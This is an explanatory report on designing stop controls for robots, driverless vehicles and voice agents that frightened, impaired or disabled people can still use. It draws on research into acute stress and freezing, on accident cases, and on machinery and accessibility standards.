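# Stop controls for robots, driverless vehicles and voice agents that work for panicked, impaired and disabled users

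## What a stop control has to do, and for whom

A stop control is anything that lets a person interrupt a machine or an AI agent while it is acting. Examples include the familiar red button on a factory robot, a grip that halts a machine when the hand lets go, a spoken word, and a call to a remote operator who can stop a driverless car. Engineers designed most stop controls for trained workers who were fit, reasonably calm, and knew where the button was. But robots now work in homes and hospitals, driverless cars carry paying passengers, and voice agents (programs that hold a spoken conversation and carry out tasks) take instructions from anyone who speaks to them. Some of these users are blind, unable to lift an arm, drunk or terrified, and a few will be unconscious when a stop is most needed.

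The person who needs the control may not own the machine. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) imagines an AI agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person present is a child with no account on the system. The child is best placed to act but has no permission to. An escalator's red stop button avoids this problem because it works for anyone who presses it.

### Stop, pause, cancel and off

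An emergency stop is a stop control for use in danger. Under the international standard, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), a single human action triggers it, it overrides the machine's other functions, and it holds until someone resets it by hand.

A paused machine is expected to carry on. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, gives the example of a driver who interrupts automatic parking while a group of small children walks past. The parking system stays active in the background, and either the driver or the system can resume the manoeuvre. A machine that has caught someone's sleeve should not resume by itself, so a pause is a poor substitute for an emergency stop. It may still be worth having alongside one, because restarting after an emergency stop can be slow and costly. Herrmann argues that people therefore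 avoid the button and let a doubtful process run. This is plausible, but Herrmann supports it only with examples and does not measure how often it happens.

A cancel button withdraws a task. If a customer cancels a delivery, the robot may turn round and drive home, and could still hit someone in its way. An off switch cuts the electricity supply, but a machine can keep moving without power. Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, a help page for motor drives, warns people to stay out of a machine's working area while it coasts down. The International Electrotechnical Commission, or IEC (2026), allows an emergency stop device to form part of an "emergency switching off" system too, but treats emergency switching off as a separate function under a different standard.

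### Stop categories, and when standing still is dangerous

Machinery engineers classify stops by what happens to the power.

- **Stop category 0** cuts power to the motors at once. ABB's *Protective stop and emergency stop*, from the manual for an industrial robot controller, describes this as removing power immediately in the drive units.
- **Stop category 1** brakes the machine under power and then cuts the power. The same ABB controller uses the robot's own motors to slow it, and removes power after about one second.
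- **Stop category 2** brakes the machine and leaves the power on. A feeding robot that halts with a full spoon held level would be an example.

A load with a lot of momentum stops faster under active braking than by coasting with the power cut, and an unstable load may topple unless the machine slows gently, according to Control Design's *What is an emergency stop?* (2023). Category 1 suits both loads. Category 2 is more contentious because it leaves the motor powered and able to move. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry by the sensor manufacturer wenglor, permits categories 0 and 1 in dangerous situations but not category 2.

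That rule works for machines that are harmless without power, but a walking humanoid robot falls when its power is cut, perhaps onto the person who pressed the button. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, built a work cell around a two-legged robot in which the emergency stop commands the robot to stand still while its motors keep it balanced. They tentatively compare this to category 1, but it also fits the description of category 2 for as long as the robot stands under power. Established methods let them assess the chain from the button to the point where the stop command leaves the safety controller. After that, the stop depends on the robot's balancing software, which has no certified failure rate.

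A machine can endanger its user by stopping in the wrong place. In October 2026, a man died after his wheelchair stopped on a railway crossing in Puyallup, Washington. KIRO 7's *Wheelchair malfunction on Puyallup train tracks may have caused man’s death* (2026) reports that, according to police, video showed the chair starting and stopping intermittently. The suspected cause is a fault in the chair, not a stop control, but a working stop control used on the crossing would also leave its user on the tracks.

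Abruptly halting a chemical plant can release heat and pressure that the running process keeps in check, so operators shut it down in a set order, according to Perez. On the London Underground, the passenger alarm applies the emergency brake only when part of the train is at a platform. Otherwise the train continues to the next station, on the principle that staff can deal with an emergency better there, according to *Uncontrolled evacuation of a London Underground train at Holland Park station* (2014), a report by RAIB, Britain's rail accident investigators. Driverless vehicles are likewise meant to reach a stable stopped state, called the minimal risk condition, when they cannot or should not continue.

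A frightened stranger has no time to work out which of these stops is the right one, so the designer has to choose it in advance. The ISO standard includes a design rule that the decision to press should not require the user to consider the effects.

### The stop sequence

A successful stop takes six steps. The person has to notice the danger, decide to stop the machine, find the control and operate it. The machine then has to stop, and the person has to learn that it has stopped. In real cases, failures have occurred at every step.

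Recognising that a stop is needed takes more than a signal. In 2014, alarms sounded in the control room of a DuPont plant in La Porte, Texas, during a chemical release. The operators attributed them to a familiar, less serious problem, even though they were trained and sitting in front of their instruments. Four workers died. Perez cites the case to show that a stop mechanism is useless until someone recognises the condition that calls for it.

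People also see a danger and still do not stop the machine. Shortly before five in the morning on February 27, 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and the steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and two pulled at him briefly. Nobody pressed the marked stop button until a transit employee did at 5:21. The man died ten days later. Professionals hesitate too. Perez cites an aviation finding that only about 3% of unstable landing approaches end in the go-around (abandoning the landing and climbing away) that the rules require. The reason for hesitating can be small. In a workshop that *Somatic Safety* (2025) documents, dancers moved with robot arms while colleagues stood by with stop buttons. One colleague pressed hers when an arm came close to a dancer's thigh, and said afterwards that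 she had worried about spoiling the dancer's enjoyment.

Where the manufacturer puts a stop control affects how easily users can find it. *Equanimity in HRI* (2026), a paper on human-robot interaction, notes that the robot Pepper has its button on its back, just below the neck, while the robot Tiago has one on its base. An alarmed person facing Pepper must reach around behind it. Users who find the control may still be unable to operate it. In *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026), people steered a home robot with muscle signals, but its stop button was on the robot's head, for a researcher or caregiver to press.

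The machine then has to respond. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) considers a robot that keeps moving after a patient or radiographer has asked it to stop. The possible causes, which look identical to the user, include failed speech recognition, a missed touch on the screen and a software error.

Designers can easily leave out the last step, because by then the machine has stopped. The workshop colleague with the button remembered thinking "my God, I haven't pressed it properly". At Holland Park station in 2013, smoke entered an Underground train and a passenger alarm stopped it within about five metres. Passengers could feel that it had stopped, but they could not tell whether anyone had understood the alarm, because the doors stayed locked and they perceived little or no response from the driver. They set off seven alarms in almost three minutes, and about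 13 people, some of them children, climbed out between the carriages. The silence after the train stopped had created a new hazard, and the same thing happened on a larger scale at Clapham Common in 2023. RAIB's *Report 03/2024* (2024) estimates that around 100 of the 500 passengers there got themselves out, some through broken windows.

### Why six good steps can make a poor control

Suppose that each step succeeds 95% of the time, and that success at one step has no bearing on the others. The chance that all six succeed is 0.95 multiplied by itself six times:

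0.95⁶ ≈ 0.735, or about 74%.

About one in four needed stops fails, even though each step looks reliable on its own. For the whole sequence to succeed 95% of the time, each step would have to succeed slightly more than 99% of the time.

The assumption that the steps are independent is doubtful. Fear can affect noticing, deciding and pressing together, and blindness can make it harder to notice a silent hazard, find a flat button and read a confirmation on a screen. In another invented case, nine users in ten manage each step 99% of the time, and the tenth manages each step only 59% of the time. The average per step is still 95%. The success rate for the whole sequence across all users rises from 74% to about 85%, even though the sequence succeeds only about 4% of the time for the tenth user, who in effect has no stop control.

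Danger can also lower the chance of success at every step for someone who would normally cope. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, the whole sequence succeeds only about 26% of the time. A test on calm volunteers would not show this drop.

Safety engineers already doubt that duplicated hardware channels fail independently. Ding and colleagues, for example, use a common-cause factor of 10% when they assess duplicated safety channels, which means they assume that one failure in ten disables both. There is at least as much reason to doubt that the human steps fail independently.

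### Describing users by what they can do

A medical diagnosis is of limited help in designing a stop control, because two people with the same condition may differ completely in whether they can press a button. Microsoft's *Understanding function to design for disabilities* advises engineers to think about function instead, partly because most of them lack the medical vocabulary. For a stop control, the relevant functions are seeing, hearing, speaking, reaching, pressing, understanding and staying conscious at the moment of danger.

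| Step | What the user may need to do | A limit that can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the danger | See, hear, understand, stay conscious | Smoke hides a moving arm |
| Decide to stop | Understand, stay conscious | Alcohol slows judgement |
| Find the control | See, or reach and feel for it | A blind user faces a flat touchscreen |
| Operate it | Reach and press, or speak | A broken arm, or loss of speech |
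| Have the machine obey | Speak clearly, if it works by voice | Software fails to recognise slurred speech |
| Learn that it has obeyed | See, hear or feel the response | A deaf user gets only a spoken confirmation |

These limits last for different lengths of time. Blindness is usually permanent, a broken arm is temporary, and a limit caused by smoke or noise is situational, ending when the surroundings change. Microsoft's *Inclusive 101* gives the examples of a person who has one arm, a person with an injured arm and a new parent holding a baby, all of whom need a control that works with one hand. Microsoft estimates that 26,000 people in the United States lose an upper limb each year, and that more than 20 million have a comparable limit when temporary and situational ones are included. The larger figure is a rough sum of very different circumstances, but it is enough to show that one-handed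 use is an ordinary requirement.

One person may have several limits at once. A passenger can be hard of hearing all her life, have a wrist in plaster this month and sit in a smoke-filled cabin for the next two minutes. Backup controls tend to fall short in such cases. A voice command helps someone who cannot press a button, but not if an alarm drowns out their voice. *Matching Input and Output Devices and Physical Disabilities for Human-Robot Workstations* (2024) suggests a foot button for workers who cannot use their hands, which can help someone with a broken arm but not someone paralysed from the neck down. A second control adds most when it relies on an ability that the first does not need.

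### Missed and false activations

A stop control can fail in two ways. A missed activation is a stop that someone needed but nobody triggered, or that came too late, as at Davis station. A false activation is a stop that someone triggers by accident, through a misunderstanding or as a prank. Making a control easier to find and operate tends to reduce missed activations but increase false ones.

Escalators show the trade-off between making a stop control easy to use and preventing its misuse. Washington's transit authority at first avoided publicising its stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. Boston's authority ran a campaign urging people to use the buttons after a death on an escalator at Davis station. When the same escalator trapped a second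 person in July 2026, someone stopped it within about two minutes. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that the victim escaped with a hand injury. One rescue isn't enough to show that the campaign worked, particularly as the person who pressed the button was standing just ahead of the victim.

The fear of pranks has some basis. Perez cites a British train operator, Greater Anglia, that counted 219 malicious alarm activations in 2018, with more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. Such delays are a nuisance, which is a very different kind of loss from a death on an escalator.

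The mammography hazard analysis rates an unrecognised stop request as high and an unintended stop as low, but some of its remedies conflict. It proposes several redundant channels (voice, screen and a manual control) to prevent missed stops. To prevent false stops, it proposes stricter filtering of speech and a button that the user must uncover, or press and hold. Each added channel gives people another way to trigger a stop by mistake, and a patient with weak hands may be unable to hold a button down. A change that prevents one missed stop a year but adds 200 false ones is worth making only if the missed stop would do more harm than all 200 false ones together. That may be an easy choice for a slow robot arm, but it is harder for an escalator, where a needless emergency stop can make people fall.

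## How acute stress changes what people can do

Acute stress is the short-lived bodily and mental response to a threat. Frightened or surprised people respond late, forget what someone told them, keep repeating an action that isn't working, or do nothing at all. Researchers have better evidence for these failures than for the tunnel vision, useless fingers and stampeding crowds described in popular accounts.

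Most of this evidence comes from pilots, parachutists, drivers and disaster survivors, and hardly any from people pressing stop buttons, so designers have to infer how stress would affect the use of a stop button. Simulator studies are also limited because the volunteers know they are safe. Disaster survivors faced real danger, but investigators have to reconstruct what they did from memories and witness statements.

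### Startle and surprise

Startle is the body's reaction to something sudden, loud or threatening. It begins within about a tenth of a second, with a blink, raised shoulders and curling fingers. Surprise is the mental reaction to something unexpected. The two often occur together, but thunder in a forecast storm can startle people without surprising them much, and a screen that quietly goes dark can do the reverse.

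Even airline pilots, who rehearse emergencies regularly and should cope better than a passenger in a driverless car, can struggle when an emergency differs from their drills. Steve Casner, a psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested eighteen working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, reports that all eighteen responded correctly when an emergency matched their training, but that the pilots often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies arose in unfamiliar ways. Casner attributes this to predictable drills, which give pilots little practice at recognising an emergency.

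Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, pointed out that Casner's team had not checked how surprised the pilots were. In their own, more tightly controlled experiment, twenty airline pilots practised recovering from a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. Each pilot then faced the same stall twice, once after the researchers announced it and once while looking down to rate motion sickness, believing that the experiment had moved on to a study of disorientation.

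| | Expected stall | Unexpected stall |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to first response | 2.0 seconds | 4.1 seconds |
| Began by pushing the nose down, as the procedure requires | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Switched off the automatic throttle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Avoided late or repeated stall warnings | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used the trim control to help keep the nose down | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

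All the pilots recovered safely. Their anxiety ratings did not differ significantly between the two stalls, so surprise was enough to cause the errors without terror, even though the pilots had practised the procedure shortly beforehand. Some of the extra two seconds was probably spent looking back up at the instruments. The figure is still relevant to a stop control, because a passenger whose car goes wrong will often be looking at a phone and will also have to look up.

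During a delay of 2.1 seconds, a robot arm moving at a quarter of a metre per second travels about half a metre, and a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 29 metres. A designer who assumes the response time of a volunteer waiting for a signal will underestimate both distances.

Startle has a smaller measured effect. In *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026), 26 pilots flew eight short simulator scenarios, some with events such as a lightning strike or an engine failure. While flying, they listened to spoken numbers and clicked a button once for odd numbers and twice for even ones. Each extra point on a five-point startle scale slowed the clicks by 49 milliseconds, or about a fifth of a second across the whole scale. Surprise had no separate effect once the analysis allowed for startle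 and for differences between scenarios. Chen and colleagues think real emergencies would startle pilots more than the simulator did.

The timing of the effect may be more useful to a designer than its size. Responses were slowest to the first number after the event. They recovered quickly after the lightning strike, which needed no action, but stayed slow for the full 28 seconds of measurement when the pilot had to struggle to control the aircraft. An instruction that a machine speaks only once, immediately after a startling event, therefore comes when people are slowest to respond. The machine should repeat the instruction, and preferably the user should not need it.

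### Does vision narrow?

Laboratory work shows that threat changes how people see. Roelofs (2017), in *Freeze for action*, describes an experiment in which volunteers judged which way striped patches tilted, sometimes while expecting a mild electric shock. Under threat, they judged the tilt of coarse stripes better and fine stripes worse. The volunteers whose hearts slowed most, a bodily sign of freezing, also improved most on the coarse stripes. This is not quite the same as tunnel vision, by which people may mean that the edges of the visual field disappear or that attention settles on one thing and misses the rest.

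*Why so many people perish needlessly in emergencies* (Jarrett, 2008) describes a study in which the psychologist John Leach and a colleague tested the attention of 14 Royal Air Force crew members during a two-week survival exercise. The crew became worse at picking out relevant information and at staying focused, but no worse at switching attention. These effects came from cold, hardship and days outdoors, so they may be a poor guide to attention in the first ten seconds after a robot grabs someone's sleeve.

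An eye-tracking study, *Stressed and rushed?* (Doroc, 2026), found that stress and time pressure together scattered people's attention rather than narrowing it. Its 42 participants had to decide whether a set of items could fit in a backpack and still reach a target value. Before one of their two sessions, they gave a speech and did sums aloud in front of unsmiling observers. When they were both stressed and short of time, they looked at more of the items but spent less time looking at them before moving on. Scattered attention could be just as bad as tunnel vision for someone searching a dashboard.

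None of these experiments measured how wide a field people could see. The best-supported advice is that a frightened person should be able to recognise a stop control from its overall shape and contrast, without reading a small label. Even this is an extrapolation, because the shock experiment tested striped patches rather than buttons.

### Remembering and deciding

Leach's work with parachutists gives a reason to be wary of any control that needs instructions. In *Survival psychology*, Leach (2011) reports that 11% of parachuting deaths are "no pull" deaths, in which the main parachute fails and the parachutist does not open the reserve. One of the victims had made more than 2,300 jumps. To look for a cause, Leach and a colleague gave novice and experienced parachutists a test of working memory, the small store of information that a person can hold and use at one moment. The parachutists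 had to remember words while doing sums, shortly before a jump, after landing and on a day without a jump.

Both groups did worse before jumping, and to the same degree. They produced fewer right words but no wrong ones, which Leach takes as a sign that they had trouble retrieving anything from long-term memory. The link between this impairment and the no-pull deaths is a hypothesis, because nobody tested a parachutist's memory during a malfunction, and a person may fail to pull for other reasons, such as a blow to the head. But the impairment itself fits with laboratory results. *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (2016), a meta-analysis, found that acute stress impairs working memory and cognitive flexibility, the ability to change approach.

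A stop control should therefore have no menu and should not require the user to remember anything, such as a code word learned at the start of the ride or a second step. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes an emergency in which some people put on gas masks but suffocated because they had missed the second step of opening the filters.

Leach also argues that stress disrupts routine actions less than new ones, because familiar surroundings can trigger routines without much conscious control. This is a reason to put a stop control where users normally reach, and to let them press it once before they need it. But Casner's pilots transferred their practice in one predictable situation poorly to others, so a single press may not help much.

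The evidence on decisions is less consistent. Starcke and Brand (2012), in *Decision-making under stress*, reviewed human studies published between 1985 and 2011 and concluded that stress affects decisions, but can help or harm depending on the task. A later literature review, which the Dutch research centre BRAIC summarises in *New publication about the negative effects of acute stress on decision-making* (2024), found a generally negative effect in studies of civilians and animals. *Risky Decision Making Under Stressful Conditions* reports that some experiments found stress makes men take more risks and women fewer, while others found no such difference. *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting*, a meta-analysis of 11 studies, found no consistent change in people's willingness under stress to wait for a larger sum rather than take a smaller one sooner.

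Time pressure may explain some of the disagreement. In the backpack experiment, stress alone had little or no effect on the quality of decisions. When stressed people were also running out of time, they answered "no" more often, and their overall accuracy dropped by five percentage points. On the problems that did have a solution, it fell from 83% to 57%, which is close to guessing. The researchers had not planned to test this combination, and Doroc says follow-up studies are under way, so the numbers are provisional.

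A designer can't predict from this evidence whether a frightened person will press the stop control too readily or too late. A message asking "Are you sure you want to stop?" seems unwise because it adds a decision under time pressure. Where a mistaken stop would do little harm, the machine should stop first and ask afterwards.

### Freezing

Some people do not act at all. In *Why people 'freeze' in an emergency*, Leach (2004) analysed witness statements, survivor debriefings and official reports from shipwrecks and aircraft emergencies, and found that witnesses often described victims freezing. When a Boeing 737 caught fire at Manchester airport in 1985, killing 55 people, some passengers sat motionless until smoke overtook them. The official inquiry into the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform found that many people had apparently made no attempt to leave the accommodation block.

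*Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies* puts the share of people who freeze at 15%, so a sizeable minority may not press anything. Treating this figure like a component's failure rate in a safety calculation would be a mistake, because witnesses cannot easily tell a person who is frozen from one who is injured or waiting for the crew's orders. Leach (2005), in *Cognitive paralysis in an emergency*, proposes that trained people have a suitable response ready, while untrained people either do something stereotyped or irrational, or do nothing. Leach offers this as an explanation of the reports and did not test it in an experiment.

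Laboratory researchers use the word "freezing" for a briefer, more useful response. According to Roelofs, the brain puts a brake on movement while the body stays tense and ready, so the person can take in the threat and then act. Roelofs describes a Dutch police officer who froze for a moment when a man attacked with a knife, and then shot the attacker. A hostage quoted by Leach remembered staring at a gunman for "probably about two seconds". A pause like this delays a stop, whereas the immobility at Manchester prevented any response. It is unclear whether the two have the same cause.

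Freezing also creates a problem for release-to-stop controls, which halt the machine when the user lets go. Muscles tense during freezing, and the startle reflex curls the fingers, so a frightened user may grip harder and keep the machine running. Neither Roelofs nor Chen and colleagues tested such a control, but the bodily reaction is well enough established that designers should plan for users who clench the control as well as those who let go. No manual control will work for a user who stays frozen, so the machine has to detect the danger itself or let someone else stop it.

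### Pressing the wrong thing

A car's brake pedal is the stop control people use most, and drivers sometimes miss it. In the 1980s, drivers of many makes of car reported that the vehicle shot forward at full power just after they started it and that the brakes failed. Schmidt's *Unintended acceleration* (1989) reviews the evidence that these drivers had their right foot on the accelerator while intending to brake. The episodes could last up to 12 seconds.

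According to Schmidt, ordinary variation in the muscles occasionally causes a driver's foot to land slightly off target when reaching for the brake. The car moves, the driver presses harder on what they think is the brake, and the car goes faster. Drivers typically do not switch off the ignition, shift to neutral or pull the parking brake, Schmidt wrote in a newspaper article, *Braking Bad*.

Drivers can press the wrong pedal without being afraid, and fear probably does more to prolong the error than to start it. Schmidt and Young (2010), in *Cars gone wild*, searched more than a million North Carolina police reports from 1979 to 1995 and found 3,740 crashes that pedal errors had clearly caused. About 84% of these began in unhurried conditions, and in about three-quarters the foot had slipped off the brake. Only 8% counted as hurried, so haste can hardly be the main cause. However, the sample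 leaves out many drivers who never realised or admitted their mistake, and the researchers had to judge from an officer's short account whether the driver had been in a hurry.

Training does not remove the problem either. Professional bus drivers use the same two pedals every day, yet London's transport authority counted 244 pedal confusion incidents on its buses between April 2010 and January 2022, with 75 injuries (Ekambaram, Frox and colleagues, 2023, *Pedal Misapplication Study*).

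The most successful remedy was an interlock that manufacturers fitted to hold the gear lever in Park until the driver pressed the brake, so that pressing the accelerator by mistake did not move the car. Schmidt and Young report that this cut cases of unintended acceleration at start-up by about 60%, which also counts against the theory that a hidden fault in the cars caused them. The equivalent for a robot or a driverless car is to keep any control that starts movement well away from the stop control, and to treat a press just outside the stop button as a stop.

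Repeated presses need the same tolerance. If a button stops the machine on the first press and restarts it on the second, a frightened person who keeps pressing it would restart the machine. ISO's emergency stop standard requires a manual reset, which guards against this, but a touchscreen button in an app may lack this protection. The user also needs to know immediately whether the press has worked, because a driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake has no reason to move their foot. New London buses have needed a pedal indicator light since 2019.

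The pedal crashes are weak evidence for the common claim that fine motor skill collapses under stress, since most of them began calmly and involved a large movement of the leg. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, pilots had to make some of their clicks in pairs less than half a second apart, and greater startle slowed them without significantly reducing their accuracy. Their accuracy did fall by about 26 percentage points during the engine failure, when they were fighting to keep the aircraft straight, but that looks more like an effect of having busy hands than of losing control of them. The test may have been too easy, and the fear too mild, to rule out a collapse in real danger. A large button is still a sensible precaution, and experiments on button size support it better than the common claim does.

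### The dispute over panic

In everyday speech, "panicking" means being very afraid. "Mass panic" is the stronger claim that people in a crowd become impulsive and selfish, stop coordinating, and spread this state to one another. *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies* describes this as the earliest view of how the public behaves in disasters, and one that supposedly explained why so many people died in evacuations they could have survived.

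Survivors' own accounts do not fit the older theory well. *Feelings, Thoughts, and Behaviors During Disaster* describes interviews with 125 survivors of various European disasters. Fear was among the reactions they mentioned most, but the behaviour they mentioned most was supporting others and trying to save lives, and about half said they had acted calmly and rationally. A minority recalled not reacting at all, out of resignation. The interviews took place four years after the event on average, mostly in groups, and left out people who died. Survivors may also prefer to remember themselves as helpful. These are good reasons to distrust the exact proportions, but they don't support the older theory, which rests on even looser impressions of crowds.

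Behaviour that looks like panic can also make sense to the people involved. The passengers who climbed out of the smoky train at Holland Park had no sign that anyone had understood their alarms, so leaving was not obviously irrational. But fear does spread between people. In 2017, shoppers on London's Oxford Street ran and hid because they mistakenly believed there was a terrorist attack, some of them because they saw others running. On a shared shuttle, one passenger's fear could likewise lead another to use the stop control when there is no emergency.

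People's tendency to help is more useful to a designer than the fear of stampedes. If the person in danger cannot press the button, a bystander may be willing to, if they can see it and know they are allowed to use it. The riders who passed the trapped man at Davis station were in no danger themselves, so neither panic nor freezing convincingly explains why they did not press the button.

### Following a robot that has already failed

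A frightened person may also leave a machine in charge after seeing it make mistakes. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette et al., 2016), a robot guided volunteers through a building and navigated badly for half of them. The researchers then staged a fire with an alarm and artificial smoke. All 26 volunteers followed the robot, including those who had seen its mistakes a few minutes earlier. In smaller follow-up trials, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

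It is hard to say what caused this result. Volunteers may have assumed that someone competent was responsible for a robot in a university experiment. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, found instead that a robot's poor performance sharply reduced people's trust in it during a simulated evacuation through a virtual maze. That study used no real smoke or physical robot, so it neither replicates nor refutes the first experiment.

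Following a robot is also different from failing to stop one. Someone in a burning building has a reason to follow any guide, while a person whose sleeve is caught wants the machine to halt. The experiment still undermines the assumption that users who have seen a machine make mistakes will be quick to interrupt it, so a machine should not treat an unpressed stop control as evidence that nothing is wrong.

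### Users who are already impaired

The pilots and aircrew in these studies were working professionals, and the parachutists were well enough to jump. None of the studies measured response times for drunk or sedated passengers, or failure rates for residents with dementia. These users are impaired even when calm, and danger may reduce their performance less, or much more, than it reduces a pilot's.

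Earlier research links both age and cognitive impairment to pressing the wrong pedal, according to Ekambaram and colleagues. In the 43 British wrong-pedal crashes they studied, distraction and illness were the most common contributing factors related to impairment. In a laboratory task that required people to ignore distracting symbols, acute stress affected the reaction times of older adults but not of young ones (*Acute stress impacts reaction times in older but not in young adults*). A stop control that passes a test on stressed young adults could therefore still fail older users.

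Different conditions disrupt different steps of the stop sequence. A drunk or sedated passenger may not notice the danger or may not care. A person with dementia may see the button but not know what it is for, or may have forgotten an explanation from ten minutes earlier. An autistic person overwhelmed by noise and flashing lights may be unable to speak, and a louder alarm may make matters worse. Someone having a panic attack can be short of breath, dizzy and trembling, and may want to stop a machine that is working properly.

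A passenger having a panic attack may press stop because they need to get out of the car. To an engineer this looks like a false activation, because the machine had no fault. A car that keeps driving while it asks for a reason will probably make the attack worse. Pulling over would often serve this passenger better than stopping abruptly in traffic, but the passenger is in no state to choose between them, so one press should be enough and the vehicle should choose where to stop.

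## What standards and laws require, and where they conflict

Different committees wrote the two sets of rules that govern stop controls. Machinery rules protect people near dangerous machines, and many of their details suit factories, while accessibility rules protect disabled people and mostly cover buildings, ticket machines, websites and phones. A company that puts a robot in a care home may have to follow both sets, and a stop button that meets one can fail the other.

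Designers can resolve most of these conflicts by reading the clauses closely. The gaps are harder to deal with, because some of the people who most need a stop control, such as someone using a robot at home, are partly or wholly outside the scope of both sets of rules.

Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. EU authorities presume that a manufacturer who follows a harmonised standard meets the legal requirements it covers, while a manufacturer who departs from it must show compliance another way. In ISO standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, and this distinction resolves several apparent conflicts.

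### Machinery rules

The European Union's Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. A correction moved the date from 14 January, according to a table from the machinery safety firm IBF Solutions.

The regulation requires most machines to have at least one emergency stop device that people can identify, see and reach quickly. The device must stop the dangerous process as fast as possible without creating new risks, and manufacturers may not use it as a substitute for other safeguards. Portable hand-held and hand-guided machines are exempt, as are machines where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

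The regulation's section on stopping, which includes the emergency stop, also exempts a mobile machine's "travelling function", meaning its movement from place to place. An autonomous mobile machine must instead stay inside a protected enclosure, detect people and obstacles around it, or do both. Where relevant, it must also have a remote supervisor who can stop it, and it must not run while the supervisory function is off. A pedestrian pinned to a wall by a delivery robot therefore has no clear right to a button that stops its wheels. The manufacturer may still fit one, and may conclude from its risk assessment that it should.

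ISO 13850, the emergency stop standard, supplies the detail that the regulation lacks. The 2015 edition is still current, although ISO began a periodic review of it in October 2025. IDEC's *ISO13850*, a guide from a switch manufacturer, quotes the main clauses:

- The part that people press shall be red, and any background shall be yellow as far as practicable.
- Neither part should carry text or symbols.
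- A device for use by hand should be between 0.6 and 1.7 metres above the floor.
- The operator "and others who could need to actuate them" must have direct access to the devices.

The words "and others" matter for a care home or a station, because they cover visitors and passers-by as well as trained staff.

The standard also sets a minimum reliability for the stop circuit, called performance level c, which corresponds to fewer than three dangerous failures per million hours. IEC 60947-5-5 covers the electrical switch, which must latch mechanically when someone presses it. The European Commission's *Emergency Stop Devices (MD Annex I 1.2.4.3)* (2015), a paper by a working group on the older directive, adds that such switches should have direct opening action. The push then forces the contacts apart through rigid parts instead of relying on a spring, so contacts that have stuck together still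 separate. A touchscreen icon has neither a latch nor contacts of this kind, so it cannot replace the physical device, though it can be a useful extra stop control.

Among the standards specific to robots, ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots but excludes consumer products and robots that provide a service to people. ISO 13482 is more relevant to machines in homes and care settings. Its 2014 edition covers non-medical personal care robots, and its revision covers service robots in general, so manufacturers need to check which edition a certificate refers to. If a standard for a particular kind of machine differs from ISO 13850, it takes precedence over ISO 13850.

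The machinery regulation requires manufacturers to allow for variation in operators' size, strength and stamina, to avoid demanding more force than operators can exert, and to adapt controls to operators' "foreseeable characteristics". The foreseeable users of a robot in a care home include people with weak hands and poor sight. This clause is probably the best argument in machinery law for an accessible stop control, but it contains no measurements, so a manufacturer and an inspector could reasonably disagree about what it requires.

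The same clause requires manufacturers to minimise the physical and psychological stress that operators face. It covers stress that a machine may cause, but not what a frightened person can still do. The nearest provision requires that reasonably foreseeable human errors not lead to hazardous situations. The regulation also requires a release-to-stop control on self-propelled machines that a person guides on foot. It does not mention users who clench the control in fright instead of releasing it, although a manufacturer would struggle to argue that this error is unforeseeable.

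### Accessibility rules

In the United States, the ADA Standards set out what the Americans with Disabilities Act requires of buildings and facilities, including "operable parts" such as light switches, door handles and alarm pulls. According to the U.S. Access Board's *Guide to the ADA Accessibility Standards*, these parts must generally be within a wheelchair user's reach, at a height of 15 to 48 inches (0.38 to 1.22 metres). People must also be able to operate them with one hand, without tight grasping, pinching or twisting of the wrist, and with no more than five pounds of force (about 22 newtons).

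These rules are legally binding, but they may not apply to robots. According to the guide, the handle of a fixed fire extinguisher cabinet must comply, but the extinguisher inside need not. By the same reasoning, a wall-mounted button that stops a hotel lobby robot would probably have to comply, but controls on the moving robot itself probably would not. The standards also require little inside employee work areas beyond letting disabled people approach, enter and leave, so a factory can often lawfully keep its emergency stops out of a wheelchair user's reach.

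The ADA has separate guidelines for vehicles. They do not specifically address driverless vehicles, and the Department of Transportation decides which vehicles they cover, according to the U.S. Access Board's *Public Forum on Inclusive Design of AVs* (2021).

The 2021 version of EN 301 549, Europe's accessibility standard for digital products and services, has three requirements that suit a stop control well. If a part needs grasping, pinching or twisting, the product must offer another way to operate it. Users must be able to find and distinguish each part without seeing it or setting it off. If a control locks or toggles, users must be able to tell its state by touch or sound as well as by sight. The standard is voluntary in itself, but public bodies use it when they buy equipment, and EU law on public sector websites and apps refers to it.

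The European Accessibility Act has applied since 28 June 2025, through national laws that bind companies. It covers a fixed list of consumer products and services, including computers, phones, payment terminals, ticket machines, banking and online shopping. Listed products must not require a long reach or great strength, and people must be able to tell the parts of their manual controls apart by touch. Household robots are not on the list, and the act excludes self-service terminals built into vehicles, such as the screen inside a driverless car. An app that sells rides in the car may well be covered as an online shopping service, so a passenger could have a legal right to an accessible stop button on their phone but not on the car's screen.

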